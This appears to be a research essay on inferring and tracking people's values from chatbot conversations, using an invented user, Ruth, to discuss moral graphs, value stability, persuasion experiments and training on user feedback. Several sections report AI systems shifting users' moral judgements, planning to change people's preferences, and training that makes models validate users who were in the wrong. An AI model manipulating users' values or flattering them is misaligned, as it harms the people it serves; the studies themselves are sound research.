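1. A participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about choices they have made themselves, or about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.
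3. The chatbot summarises the answers on a "values card", which has a title, a short description and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes. If somebody else has already produced an equivalent card, the participant sees that one and says how well it fits.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories about fictional people who move from one card's value to another's. Each participant reads three and judges whether the person in the story became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.
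5. If a majority says yes, the graph gains a link from the first value to the second, for that context only.
6. PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages, scores the values. A value scores highly if people judged it wiser than values that themselves score highly.

One link in the graph runs from "instilling discipline" to "igniting curiosity". In the story behind it, a parent realises that the point of discipline was always to give the child a sense of achievement, and that curiosity does this better. Participants did not link curiosity to "fostering a healthy family environment". Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between those two values a shift in focus rather than a gain in wisdom, because the person has decided that something else matters.

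Five hundred people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, took part in the process. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle, in which the links led back to where they started. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. When participants saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% agreed that its position was fair.

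### How much the graph shows

The approval figures are impressive for such divisive questions, although participants may have found it easier to accept the card ranked above their own because they also saw one ranked below it. The low number of cycles is less informative than it looks, because 85 values make 3,570 pairs and the graph links at most 3% of them. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants may have been responding to the story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Writing a second story for each pair, in which the person moves the other way, would test it. If participants approved of both directions, their approval would reflect how well the stories were written rather than how the values are related.

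Another claim is that expertise rises to the top without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, participants mentioned having had one or having considered it. Their most common value was "informed autonomy", which 22% of them (about 13 people) expressed. As more participants' judgments came in, this value climbed to the top of the PageRank scores but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The method's designers hoped for this result, but it comes from one value in one scenario and a small group of people.

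The interviewer can also influence the cards. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a participant began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot interviewing her produced a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist do so would violate her own beliefs. After two more rounds she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the card she had seen doesn't include that condition. Other participants then judged a less doctrinal value, "faith-anchored personal growth", to be wiser. It isn't obvious that this value clarifies what had mattered to her, which was whether the religion is true.

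Each link in the graph means that most people think a fictional parent became wiser. The graph may summarize public opinion well, but it doesn't record how any particular person's values developed. Like Schwartz's circle, it provides a starting guess about Ruth's values.

### Could chat logs supply the links?

Moral Graph Elicitation interviews people about their values and asks them to judge stories. A system that learns only from ordinary conversation would have to find the same information in what people say without being asked. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with real ones from users' chats, which would be a step in this direction.

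Recovering the relations between values seems partly feasible. Language models are reportedly already good at identifying the moral context from a transcript. People also sometimes describe a change in their values unprompted. Ruth might tell a chatbot, "I used to think I had to be there every day. What he needs is someone who knows what they're doing, and that doesn't have to be me." Here she gives the earlier value, the later one, the context, and her reason for thinking the later one is closer to what she wanted all along.

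Without such a remark, logs are much less informative. They might show that Ruth talked about daily visits in March and about professional carers in November. She may have come to understand something in between, or she may just have become exhausted, and the logs would look the same either way. Requests for personal advice are rare in chat logs, and accounts of how someone's values have changed are probably rarer still.

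The remarks that do appear should also be treated with caution. Someone who has taken a job far away has a motive to conclude that daily visits were never what mattered. The chatbot may have suggested the new view, in which case the story in the log comes partly from a machine, as in the original method. Even if Ruth is sincere, her remark is one person's judgment about her own life, whereas a moral graph requires other people to read the story and agree, which doesn't happen in an ordinary chat.

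Logs could therefore supply more varied and realistic candidate stories than generated ones, but researchers would still have to ask people to judge them. To build a graph for Ruth alone, a system could ask her directly instead of holding a vote. For example, it could ask whether she would still feel she had let her father down if he were well cared for. Her answer to that one question would distinguish a gain in understanding from resignation better than another year of conversation logs would.

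### Assembling one person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, has proposed a way to combine everything a person reveals into a single whole. It starts with what he calls partial preferences. Each is a simple comparison, such as "A is better than B", together with the mental picture the person had when making it. When Ruth says that you don't leave your father with strangers, she may be picturing an understaffed nursing home. Her preference is partial because it applies only to the situation she pictured, so we can't infer from it what she thinks of a kind nurse who comes to the house.

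People also have preferences about their preferences. Ruth might wish she cared less about what the relatives think, and she might believe that nobody should make big decisions while exhausted. Armstrong's procedure sorts partial preferences by level, settles the most abstract ones first, and uses them to adjust how it combines the level below. For example, if Ruth's wish to care less about the relatives' opinion remains after the first round, that opinion gets less weight when the procedure ranks the two jobs. The procedure ultimately produces a utility function, which assigns a number to every way the world might go.

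This goes further than value-system learning because it treats a person's views about her own values as instructions for resolving conflicts, so it depends heavily on those views. People think about their lives every day but rarely about rules for weighing their desires, so their statements at the top level may be the least considered, and a mistake there affects everything below. For example, someone who says that feelings should never influence a decision probably doesn't want a machine to apply that rule to her marriage.

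Much of the difficulty is also in the first step, extracting a partial preference, because the system has to work out what Ruth was picturing, which she may never have described. A system that could do this reliably would already understand her about as well as a close friend does, and might not need the elaborate procedure that follows.

### Values without a fixed ranking

Most of these methods assume that a person's values form an overall ordering. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for instance, define a value system as an ordering that ranks every pair of options, allowing for ties. There are two reasons to doubt that everyone has such an ordering.

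Some values may not be comparable. Participants in the moral graph study found neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment better than the other, and Klingefjord and colleagues left about 4% of conflicts unresolved because no further value reconciled the two sides. Philosophers have a standard argument that two such values needn't be equal. Suppose Ruth can't say whether the new job would be better than staying, and the hospital then adds £500 a year to the offer. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra money would make the job better. So if she still can't say, they weren't equal, and neither was better than the other.

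One reply is that there is a right answer for Ruth that she doesn't know yet, perhaps because she can't predict how fast her father's disease will progress. More information would then help her decide, whereas it wouldn't if the values themselves were incomparable. Another reply is that she must eventually act, and her choice will reveal her ranking. But people can choose without ranking, as when they run out of time or take a friend's advice.

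The exponential choice model can't distinguish tied options from incomparable ones. It represents Ruth's indecision as an unreliable choice between two options of roughly equal worth, so it also predicts that £500 would make little difference to what she does. The distinction still matters for advice, because an assistant that believes the options are tied could reasonably let £500 settle the matter for her, while one that believes they are incomparable should leave the decision to Ruth.

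The second reason for doubt is that priorities may depend on the situation, as they seem to in Ruth's 40 conversations. Ranking the values separately for each situation would account for this, but it takes a lot of data. Three yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether a relative is ill, whether her brother can help and whether money is short, give eight possible situations, so there are an average of five conversations for each. Covering all 171 pairs of the nineteen values in all eight situations would take 1,368 estimates.

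Researchers can get by with less data by assuming that similar situations have similar effects. They can then estimate the effect of one situation using data from others like it, until they have enough data on that situation alone. Conversation is more direct, because people sometimes say what would change their priorities. If Ruth meant it when she said "Then I'd go", she told her friend how one circumstance changes hers. Inferring this from her behaviour would have required observing dozens of decisions.

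## How can a change in values be told from a change of situation?

Suppose Ruth's messages are mostly about her father in March and mostly about her work by November. If a system scored them, her benevolence score would fall and her achievement score would rise. She may have come to care more about her career, but other causes could produce the same scores.

| Cause | What might have happened | What an observer should then expect |
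|---|---|---|
| A new topic or audience | She has joined a project and writes to her manager every day | Her old scores come back when she talks to her brother |
| A new belief about the facts | Her father's new medication has stopped his falls | If he fell again, she would put him first again |
| A lasting change in values | Recognition at work has come to matter more to her | The shift appears with everyone and outlasts the project |
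| Influence from the other party | A chatbot keeps telling her that she deserves recognition | The shift starts after the chatbot raises the idea, and may fade if she stops using it |

Influence overlaps with the other causes. A chatbot that tells Ruth about a good care home gives her a new belief, while one that argues for months that she owes herself more might change her values.

New beliefs are easy to mistake for new values because either can reverse a decision. If Ruth's brother took over the visits and she then accepted the job, an observer who had missed her remark about him would see only that she had chosen to stay before and was now leaving.

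### A change in the mix of conversations

A person's average score can change just because she talks to some people more and others less. Suppose Ruth's achievement score is 4.5 when she talks to her manager and 3.0 when she talks to friends. In spring, 20% of her talk is with her manager and the rest is with friends, so her average is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.3. By autumn, her manager's share is 60%, and her average is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 3.9. Her average has risen by 0.6, though her score with each audience hasn't changed.

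The solution is to score each relationship separately, as Koo and colleagues do, and then combine the scores using the same shares in both periods. In the last column of this table, the manager's share is 40% in both periods.

| | With manager | With friends | Manager's actual share | Plain average | Average at a fixed 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4.5 | 3.0 | 20% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Autumn, if only the mix changed | 4.5 | 3.0 | 60% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
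| Autumn, if both scores also fell by 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 60% | 3.4 | 3.1 |

In the bottom row, Ruth expresses less concern for achievement in both relationships than in spring, yet her plain average is higher. A system that tracked only the average would get the direction of the change wrong.

Fixing the shares can discard evidence of a change in values, just as controlling for topic can. Ruth may be writing to her manager more often because her career now matters more to her.

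### Why contexts have to recur

A simple model makes the general difficulty clearer:

expressed value = underlying value + effect of the context + noise

The underlying value changes slowly, while the effect of context changes whenever Ruth switches listener or subject. Suppose she leaves the hospital in June. All her recorded conversations before June are with her manager, where she averages 4.5 for achievement, and all those after June are with friends, where she averages 3.0. Perhaps her underlying value stayed at 3.75, and talking to her manager raised her score by 0.75 while talking to friends lowered it by 0.75. Or perhaps the listener made no difference, and the value itself fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

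Every split between these two explanations fits the data equally well, because adding any number to her underlying value after June and subtracting the same number from the effect of talking to friends leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Even a thousand more messages to friends wouldn't separate the two explanations, since they would only confirm that she averages 3.0 with friends.

Now suppose that she talks to both before and after June. Her score falls from 4.5 to 4.2 with her manager and from 3.0 to 2.7 with her friends. Comparing each relationship with itself cancels the effect of the context:

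(new value + effect of manager) − (old value + effect of manager) = new value − old value = −0.3

One recurring context would be enough to detect a change in Ruth's values if the model were exactly right. A second provides a check. If her score fell with her manager but not with her friends, the cause would more likely be her relationship with her manager than a change in her values. Even with many recurring contexts, an observer can work out only how much her values changed, not their level, because nobody can observe what she would say in no context at all.

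The calculation assumes that a recurring context has the same effect each time. But her manager may start asking about different things after a promotion, which would make their conversations a different context even though the listener is the same. Matching conversations by topic and type of decision as well as by listener reduces this problem but leaves fewer matches to compare.

Timing helps somewhat. A score that jumps on the day Ruth changes jobs and then stays level probably reflects the job. But major events can change contexts and values together. If her father died, the conversations about his care would end, and she might also come to see her career differently. Koo and colleagues' participants traced some of the shifts in their profiles to life events and changes of role, after which the old context may never return.

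Survey researchers face the same kind of problem with age. A person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, so no survey can fully separate the effects of growing older, belonging to a generation and living through particular years. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024), Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most differences between age groups to age. An earlier analysis of data from the same Dutch panel attributed them to generation, though the two teams found mostly similar patterns.

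### How stable values are

If lasting changes in values are rare, an observer should want more evidence before inferring one. Smallenbroek and Stanciu followed 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 for up to 11 years. About half the variation in their value scores was between people, and the rest was between the same person's answers at different times.

People's values may change less than that suggests. Differences in people's steady upward or downward trends explained only 1.2% to 2.4% of the variation, and the full model left 40% to 53% unexplained. Much of the rest is probably measurement error or passing influences, especially as some of the scales were very short, such as the one for hedonism, whose only item was "a comfortable life".

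The average changes were slow. Relative to other values, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about 0.23 over 11 years. Stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 a year. Younger adults changed faster on some values, at an age when many Dutch people form families or start caring for elderly parents. People also gave universalism relatively less importance when unemployment was high. So even answers about guiding principles depend partly on the situation.

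Repeated surveys show a similar pattern. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, earlier studies found average correlations of 0.75 between people's answers six weeks apart and 0.56 between answers one to two years apart. Few people's values change much in six weeks, so the gap between 0.75 and 1 is probably mostly noise. Dividing 0.56 by 0.75 roughly corrects for that noise and suggests that people's underlying values correlate at about 0.75 over one to two years.

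Some values are more stable than others. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes an Australian study in which the two-year correlation was 0.58 for self-direction and 0.26 for power. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that values are much more stable when a person considers them highly important. So an observer should be more surprised if Ruth loses her concern for her father than if she loses her mild interest in novelty.

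Besides migration and terrorist attacks, researchers have linked changes in values to serious illness, war and a military mission in Afghanistan, according to *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*. But *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of German students, notes that changes are rarely both sudden and lasting. It also describes Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin's theory that events can change values automatically, when surroundings bring a value to mind, or through effortful, conscious thought. Months of conversation could plausibly change values in either way.

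### What changes when people are persuaded

Persuasion can change someone's opinion without changing what they value. On the ChangeMyView forum, posters invite others to change their minds and award deltas to replies that succeed, which creates a large record of changes of opinion. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues analysed more than 20,000 of the forum's discussions. About 70% of the posters who received a substantial number of replies still weren't persuaded.

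A commenter who had written five replies in a back-and-forth with the poster had almost no chance of earning a delta, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more earned one. This may be because people who are hard to persuade have longer arguments, and Tan and colleagues make no causal claims.

They also found that successful arguments shared fewer content words with the original post than unsuccessful ones on the same topic, perhaps because the successful ones contained more new information or a new perspective. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh found that commenters did slightly better when their usual values were close to the poster's. Both results would make sense if people were often persuaded by someone who shares their priorities and tells them something they didn't know.

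The forum requires posters to explain how and why their view changed when they award a delta, and these explanations could help researchers test this idea. One poster might write that a statistic surprised them, and another that they had given too little weight to other people's freedom. Sorting the explanations into new facts and new priorities would show how often posters believe each changed their view.

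Recent experiments with AI systems also seem to involve beliefs more than values. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people in the UK discuss policy issues by text with an AI system or a human persuader, for a median of 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7.

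The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information. When they limited an AI system to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Its advantage therefore seems to have come largely from how much information it could supply. Someone who comes to support a tax after reading twenty claims about its effects may still care about the same things as before. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes to policies, so it would be useful to also give participants a values questionnaire before and after the conversation.

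### Do AI systems change what people value?

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings.

The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts in the first group fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. In the second group, which included 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that participants hadn't discussed in moral terms barely changed.

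The design makes these shifts hard to interpret. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, whatever happens in between, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle. The comparison ratings don't rule this out because they mixed high and low starting points, so movements towards the middle could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but choosing at random which way the chatbot argued would have been more convincing.

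Despite its title, the study also didn't measure whether people's values changed. Someone whose values haven't changed can still judge a particular manager less harshly because the chatbot suggested a new excuse for him. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offenders changed less consistently, so the effect may have been fairly narrow.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai measured values directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to fill in versions of the PVQ-RR, a values questionnaire. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, some participants could talk to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help participants think without naming values or recommending a decision. A control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations instead.

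Participants who had talked to a model gave more weight than the control group to openness to change and self-enhancement, relative to conservation and self-transcendence. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. It came mainly from self-enhancement, and all three models moved people in a similar direction. The difference had shrunk to nearly zero after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

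A shift of 0.37 standard deviations would take almost 18 years at the fastest average rate in the Dutch panel. The studies used different measures, and some people change faster than average. Still, a shift that appears within minutes and fades by the next task is unlikely to be a lasting change in values. Rahman and colleagues accordingly distinguish a person's broader priorities, which change slowly, from the values active during a particular judgment.

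If the researchers had stopped after the second dilemma, they could easily have confused a change of situation with a change in values. A researcher who has only chatbot logs has a similar problem, because the logs record what people say while talking to the model but not what they say the next day. Profiles inferred from such logs might therefore overstate self-enhancement. Claude's habit of echoing users' values could add to the distortion.

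One conversation can't show whether the effects of daily use build up. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values still had detectable effects four weeks later. A longer trial would need to measure people's values away from the chatbot, some time after they last used it, and compare them with the values of people who hadn't used it.

Regular use of AI could also change whom people talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers asked whether participants would choose AI or a person for conversations about personal issues. According to the paper's full title, emotional support from AI shifts preferences even when people haven't chosen it. If people confide in AI more, the mix of their recorded conversations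 will change, and their average scores could change even if their values stay the same.

### Drift within a conversation

The values a chatbot expresses can also change during a conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) simulated ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a user, both language models. The scenarios set self-direction against security or universalism against power. In some conversations, the researchers steered the assistant towards one value while the simulated user pressed for the other. They steered it either with written instructions or by altering the model's internal activity, and tracked the results with a program trained to detect Schwartz values in that activity.

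Without steering, all three assistant models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the assistant and the user argued for opposing values, the side that matched this bias won in 39 of 48 cases, whether that side was the assistant or the user.

Attempts to make a model favour a value often worked at first, but the effect then faded or reversed. In one set of conversations, Qwen3-14B scored a strong 2.10 on the first turn when instructed to favour self-direction, but its score fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. Llama-3.1-8B's score held steady under the same instructions. Altering the models' internal activity caused less reversal but sometimes made them repeat themselves endlessly.

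All the speakers were models, so the study doesn't directly show how people's values respond. Liscio and colleagues also used fairly small models and didn't check their measure of values against human judgments. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a chatbot pushed a user in the direction its instructions specify. Someone investigating whether a chatbot influenced Ruth should look at what the chatbot wrote on each turn.

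### Whose preferences should count?

Even a perfect account of how Ruth changed wouldn't determine what an assistant should do for her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a version of the standard reinforcement learning model in which an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function as well as the world. They count a change as influence if the person's preferences would have developed differently had the system done nothing. Chat logs don't show what would have happened in that case, which is why control groups matter.

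The system tries to maximise a total:

total = sum over time of how good each moment is, judged by the person's preferences at …

To complete the formula, the designer has to choose which of the person's values to use, and the obvious choices are those held at the moment itself, at the start or at the end. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he sees at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100.

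If Bob judges each moment by the values he holds at that time, the total after three conspiracy theories is +100 and keeps growing, so a system that plans that far ahead has an incentive to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases. A system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about a change in a person if, in the long run, the change would leave them more satisfied on average than they could ever be without it.

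Letting Bob's future self judge everything makes this worse, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion and the initial objection no longer counts. Letting his past self judge protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he changes his mind.

Serving a person's past self can also make them miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

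Carroll and colleagues compare eight options in total, and each has a cost.

| Whose preferences decide | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The present self, moment by moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The future self | Permits any manipulation that the person ends up approving of |
| The past self | Locks in old preferences, and can leave the later self unhappy |
| The self the person would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop in better ways, and can still cause unwanted influence |
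| The present self, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves the system almost nothing it may do |
| The present self, looking only one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards tricks such as clickbait |
| A single "correct" self | Somebody has to decide which self is correct |
| Every possible self, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

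These problems arise even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change. We also can't tell from the numbers which influences are acceptable. Suppose Bob dreads exercise, rates his first run at −100, and then rates every later run at +100. The mathematics is the same as before, but many people would be glad somebody had pushed him to start.

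One approach is to compare an AI system's influence with a process that people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tests whether conversations with AI models change people's views on policy in the same way as deliberative polls, in which citizens receive balanced information about an issue and then discuss it with one another. No comparable benchmark exists for Ruth's decision about whether to move away from her father.

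She could, however, tell an assistant what kind of influence she wants. She might type, "If I start feeling guilty again, remind me why I decided to go." Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about how one's own preferences should change, and suggest adding a way to do so. Such requests are likely to come up in conversation, but following them isn't automatically safe. If her father's illness gets much worse, her guilt may be a response to that change, and an assistant that kept repeating her old reasons would be serving the preferences she had before she knew about it.

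## Can what is learned be used to train or steer an AI system?

If an assistant reminded Ruth why she had decided to go, as she had asked it to, it would be adapting to one person's instruction. Developers could use what people reveal in conversation more widely, to fit a model's advice to each user's value profile, to train the model on users' reactions to its answers, or to work out a standard for a model that millions of people share. Researchers have tried parts of all three, mostly in separate experiments.

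### Fitting advice to a value profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the first of these uses on written dilemmas. They had a language model write first-person requests for advice. Each request set two values from different higher-order groups against each other and ended with an open question. The 1,501 requests cover 132 pairs of values. To represent users, they picked 152 value profiles from the questionnaire answers of 959 Americans, choosing profiles that differed as much as possible.

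Most of the nineteen scores in a profile have nothing to do with any given question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore had a model rate how relevant each value was to the question (0, 0.5 or 1) and multiplied that rating by the user's centred score. The two values with the highest products became the targets. Here is the calculation for Ruth's question about the job, with invented relevance ratings and some invented scores:

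| Value | Ruth's centred score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | +1.27 | 1 | +1.27 |
| Achievement | +0.60 | 1 | +0.60 |
| Self-direction–action | +0.27 | 1 | +0.27 |
| Universalism–nature | +0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Power–dominance | −2.07 | 1 | −2.07 |

The targets are caring and achievement. Ruth cares more about nature than about achievement, but nature has no bearing on this decision.

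The researchers then steered the model towards the targets in three ways. The first was a prompt that named and defined the two values, along with up to two relevant values for the model to play down, such as power in Ruth's case. The second was activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. They computed the pattern for each value by comparing the model's activity on answers that express the value with its activity on answers that don't. The third was fine-tuning, in which they trained a small set of extra weights for each value on similar pairs of answers.

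A second model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and the researchers compared the order of those ratings with the order of the user's priorities. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Another model scored the reasoning from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

| What the model was given | Match with the profile | Reasoning |
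|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with the full profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and selected values | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning and selected values | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts added almost nothing. Selected values produced a better match than the full profile, by 0.08 here and by more on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model (0.354 against 0.214). So telling a model more about someone can produce advice that fits them less well. The match got worse when the researchers removed the instruction to play some values down, so part of the gain came from that instruction. A useful next test would be to give a stronger model the whole profile and have it pick out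 the relevant values itself.

Human raters found a smaller difference. When 51 people rated answers on a six-point scale, the prompt with selected values raised the average rating of the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62. Ratings of the other values hardly changed, so the effect was specific to the targeted values, but a user might not notice it. The human ratings didn't include the fine-tuned answers, which had the highest automatic scores.

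An answer can also express a value without serving it. An assistant that tells Ruth how much her devotion to her father matters will score well on caring, no matter which job it recommends. Poole and Jahanbakhsh aimed to change which values the advice reflects, not to predict what users would choose. They didn't measure whether anyone got better advice.

### The missing link to conversation

Yun and colleagues derived value profiles from conversation, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh used survey-based profiles to generate advice, but neither study tested the two steps together. Errors in a profile could easily affect the advice, since only two values are selected as targets. If a profile based on Ruth's chats put her achievement score at 0.20 instead of 0.60, self-direction would replace achievement as a target, and the advice would be about her freedom instead of her career.

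Models were worst at matching the profiles of people who put self-enhancement first, perhaps because developers train models to be considerate and cautious. Yun and colleagues' model also tended to underestimate how much people value power. Someone who cares a lot about influence and money could therefore get a profile that understates this, and then advice that gives it even less weight.

Yun and colleagues came closest to a full test by having a model answer questions in each participant's voice. But sounding like Ruth is a different task from advising her. In a proper test, researchers would recruit people who have both chat logs and questionnaire scores, write advice from each source, and check both sets against a questionnaire the participants fill in later. They should also ask the participants, some months after a real decision, which advice had been more useful.

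### Training on corrections, complaints and thanks

Developers can also skip the profile and learn from how people respond to a model's answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort these responses into five types. Ruth's messages might include one of each:

| Type | Ruth's message (invented) |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Perfect, thank you." |
| Rephrasing | "Compare the two salaries again, after rent." |
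| Complaint with a correction | "That's the yearly figure. I need the monthly one." |
| Complaint without a correction | "That can't be right." |
| Request for clarification | "What does the relocation package cover?" |

Liu and colleagues found that more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained some feedback, little of it praise. Their definition of feedback covers much more than disagreement, and most of these messages concern the task at hand.

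The simplest way to use users' reactions is to train the model towards answers that drew praise and away from answers that drew complaints. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the results were mixed. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, either with the complaint in view or from the original question alone, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. Including the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but hurt in all four on a benchmark of longer and more complex requests, where the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8 in the worst case. One explanation they suggest is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes becomes worse at following clear instructions.

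Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model work out for itself what a reply implies. After the user responds, the method asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had known what the user would say next:

signal for a word = log(probability of the word with the next message in view ÷ probability without it)

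Suppose the model had a 40% chance of opening with a friendly remark, and Ruth replies, "Just the figures, please." When the model is given her reply, the chance of that opening falls to 10%. The signal is log(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or −1.39, so training makes such openings less likely. If she changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing, which is sensible because her message is uninformative.

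Training on 14,000 real conversations produced modest improvements. One 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general helpfulness and from 83.9 to 85.0 on following instructions. Those conversations came from a collection chosen for containing feedback. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains, and the score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

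The method adapted to individuals much faster. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. But the users were simulated, and the test covered preferences about writing style. A system that adapts this quickly to each new reaction can't distinguish a lasting change in what Ruth values from a bad week. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it also can't distinguish benign signals from attempts to manipulate the model.

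### Is the feedback too noisy?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply to Liu and colleagues in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is good and the tests are at fault. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise the answers. A strong model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, while feedback raised a weak model's share from 42.7% to 77.9%. On complaints from real conversations, the strong model went from 70% to 89% with feedback and the weak one from 26% to 53%.

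They then asked another model to compare the two revisions in the real cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. It picked that revision 34% of the time for the strong model and 54% for the weak one. A developer who relied on that judge would conclude that feedback was useless or harmful. The researchers suspect that models have trouble recognising a correction they couldn't have made themselves.

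The results for planted errors are convincing, because people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the automatic test of whether an error was fixed (a kappa of 0.81). For real conversations, the kappa was only 0.24, so those percentages are not very reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised single answers and didn't train a model on the results. Feedback that helps a model repair an answer for Ruth could still be poor training data for a model that everyone uses.

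One of their smaller findings bears on that difference. A model classified only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations as feedback that should apply to every user who asked the same question. As a counterexample, they describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on that feedback would teach the system to give everyone vegan recipes. The feedback belongs in that person's profile, but even there it is ambiguous, because they may care about animals or may just be cooking for a vegan guest.

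Thanks are harder to interpret than complaints. People say thank you out of politeness. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which simulates realistic users, includes a "polite complaint", in which the user thanks the assistant and then asks for the same thing again. Liu and colleagues found that some of the praise in their logs came from users encouraging a model to break its safety rules. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in public use, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattering goodbyes are common, and to skip it when the chatbot asks a clarifying question. Its developers decided not to train the model directly on predicted thumbs-ups. Users' habit of skipping the thumbs-up after clarifying questions is especially unhelpful for learning values, because a model trained on those signals would learn to stop asking the questions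 that reveal them.

### When some users want to hear that they are right

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how the wishes of some users can change a model's behaviour towards all of them. The researchers trained a small model in conversation with simulated users and rewarded it according to how each user felt at the end. Some of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied only the share of such users, from none to half. The share in their original setting was 24.6%.

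They tested the trained models on 1,000 stories from r/AmITheAsshole, half of them written by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Before training, the model told about 34% of those people that they weren't at fault. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation. With no such users in training, it did not change.

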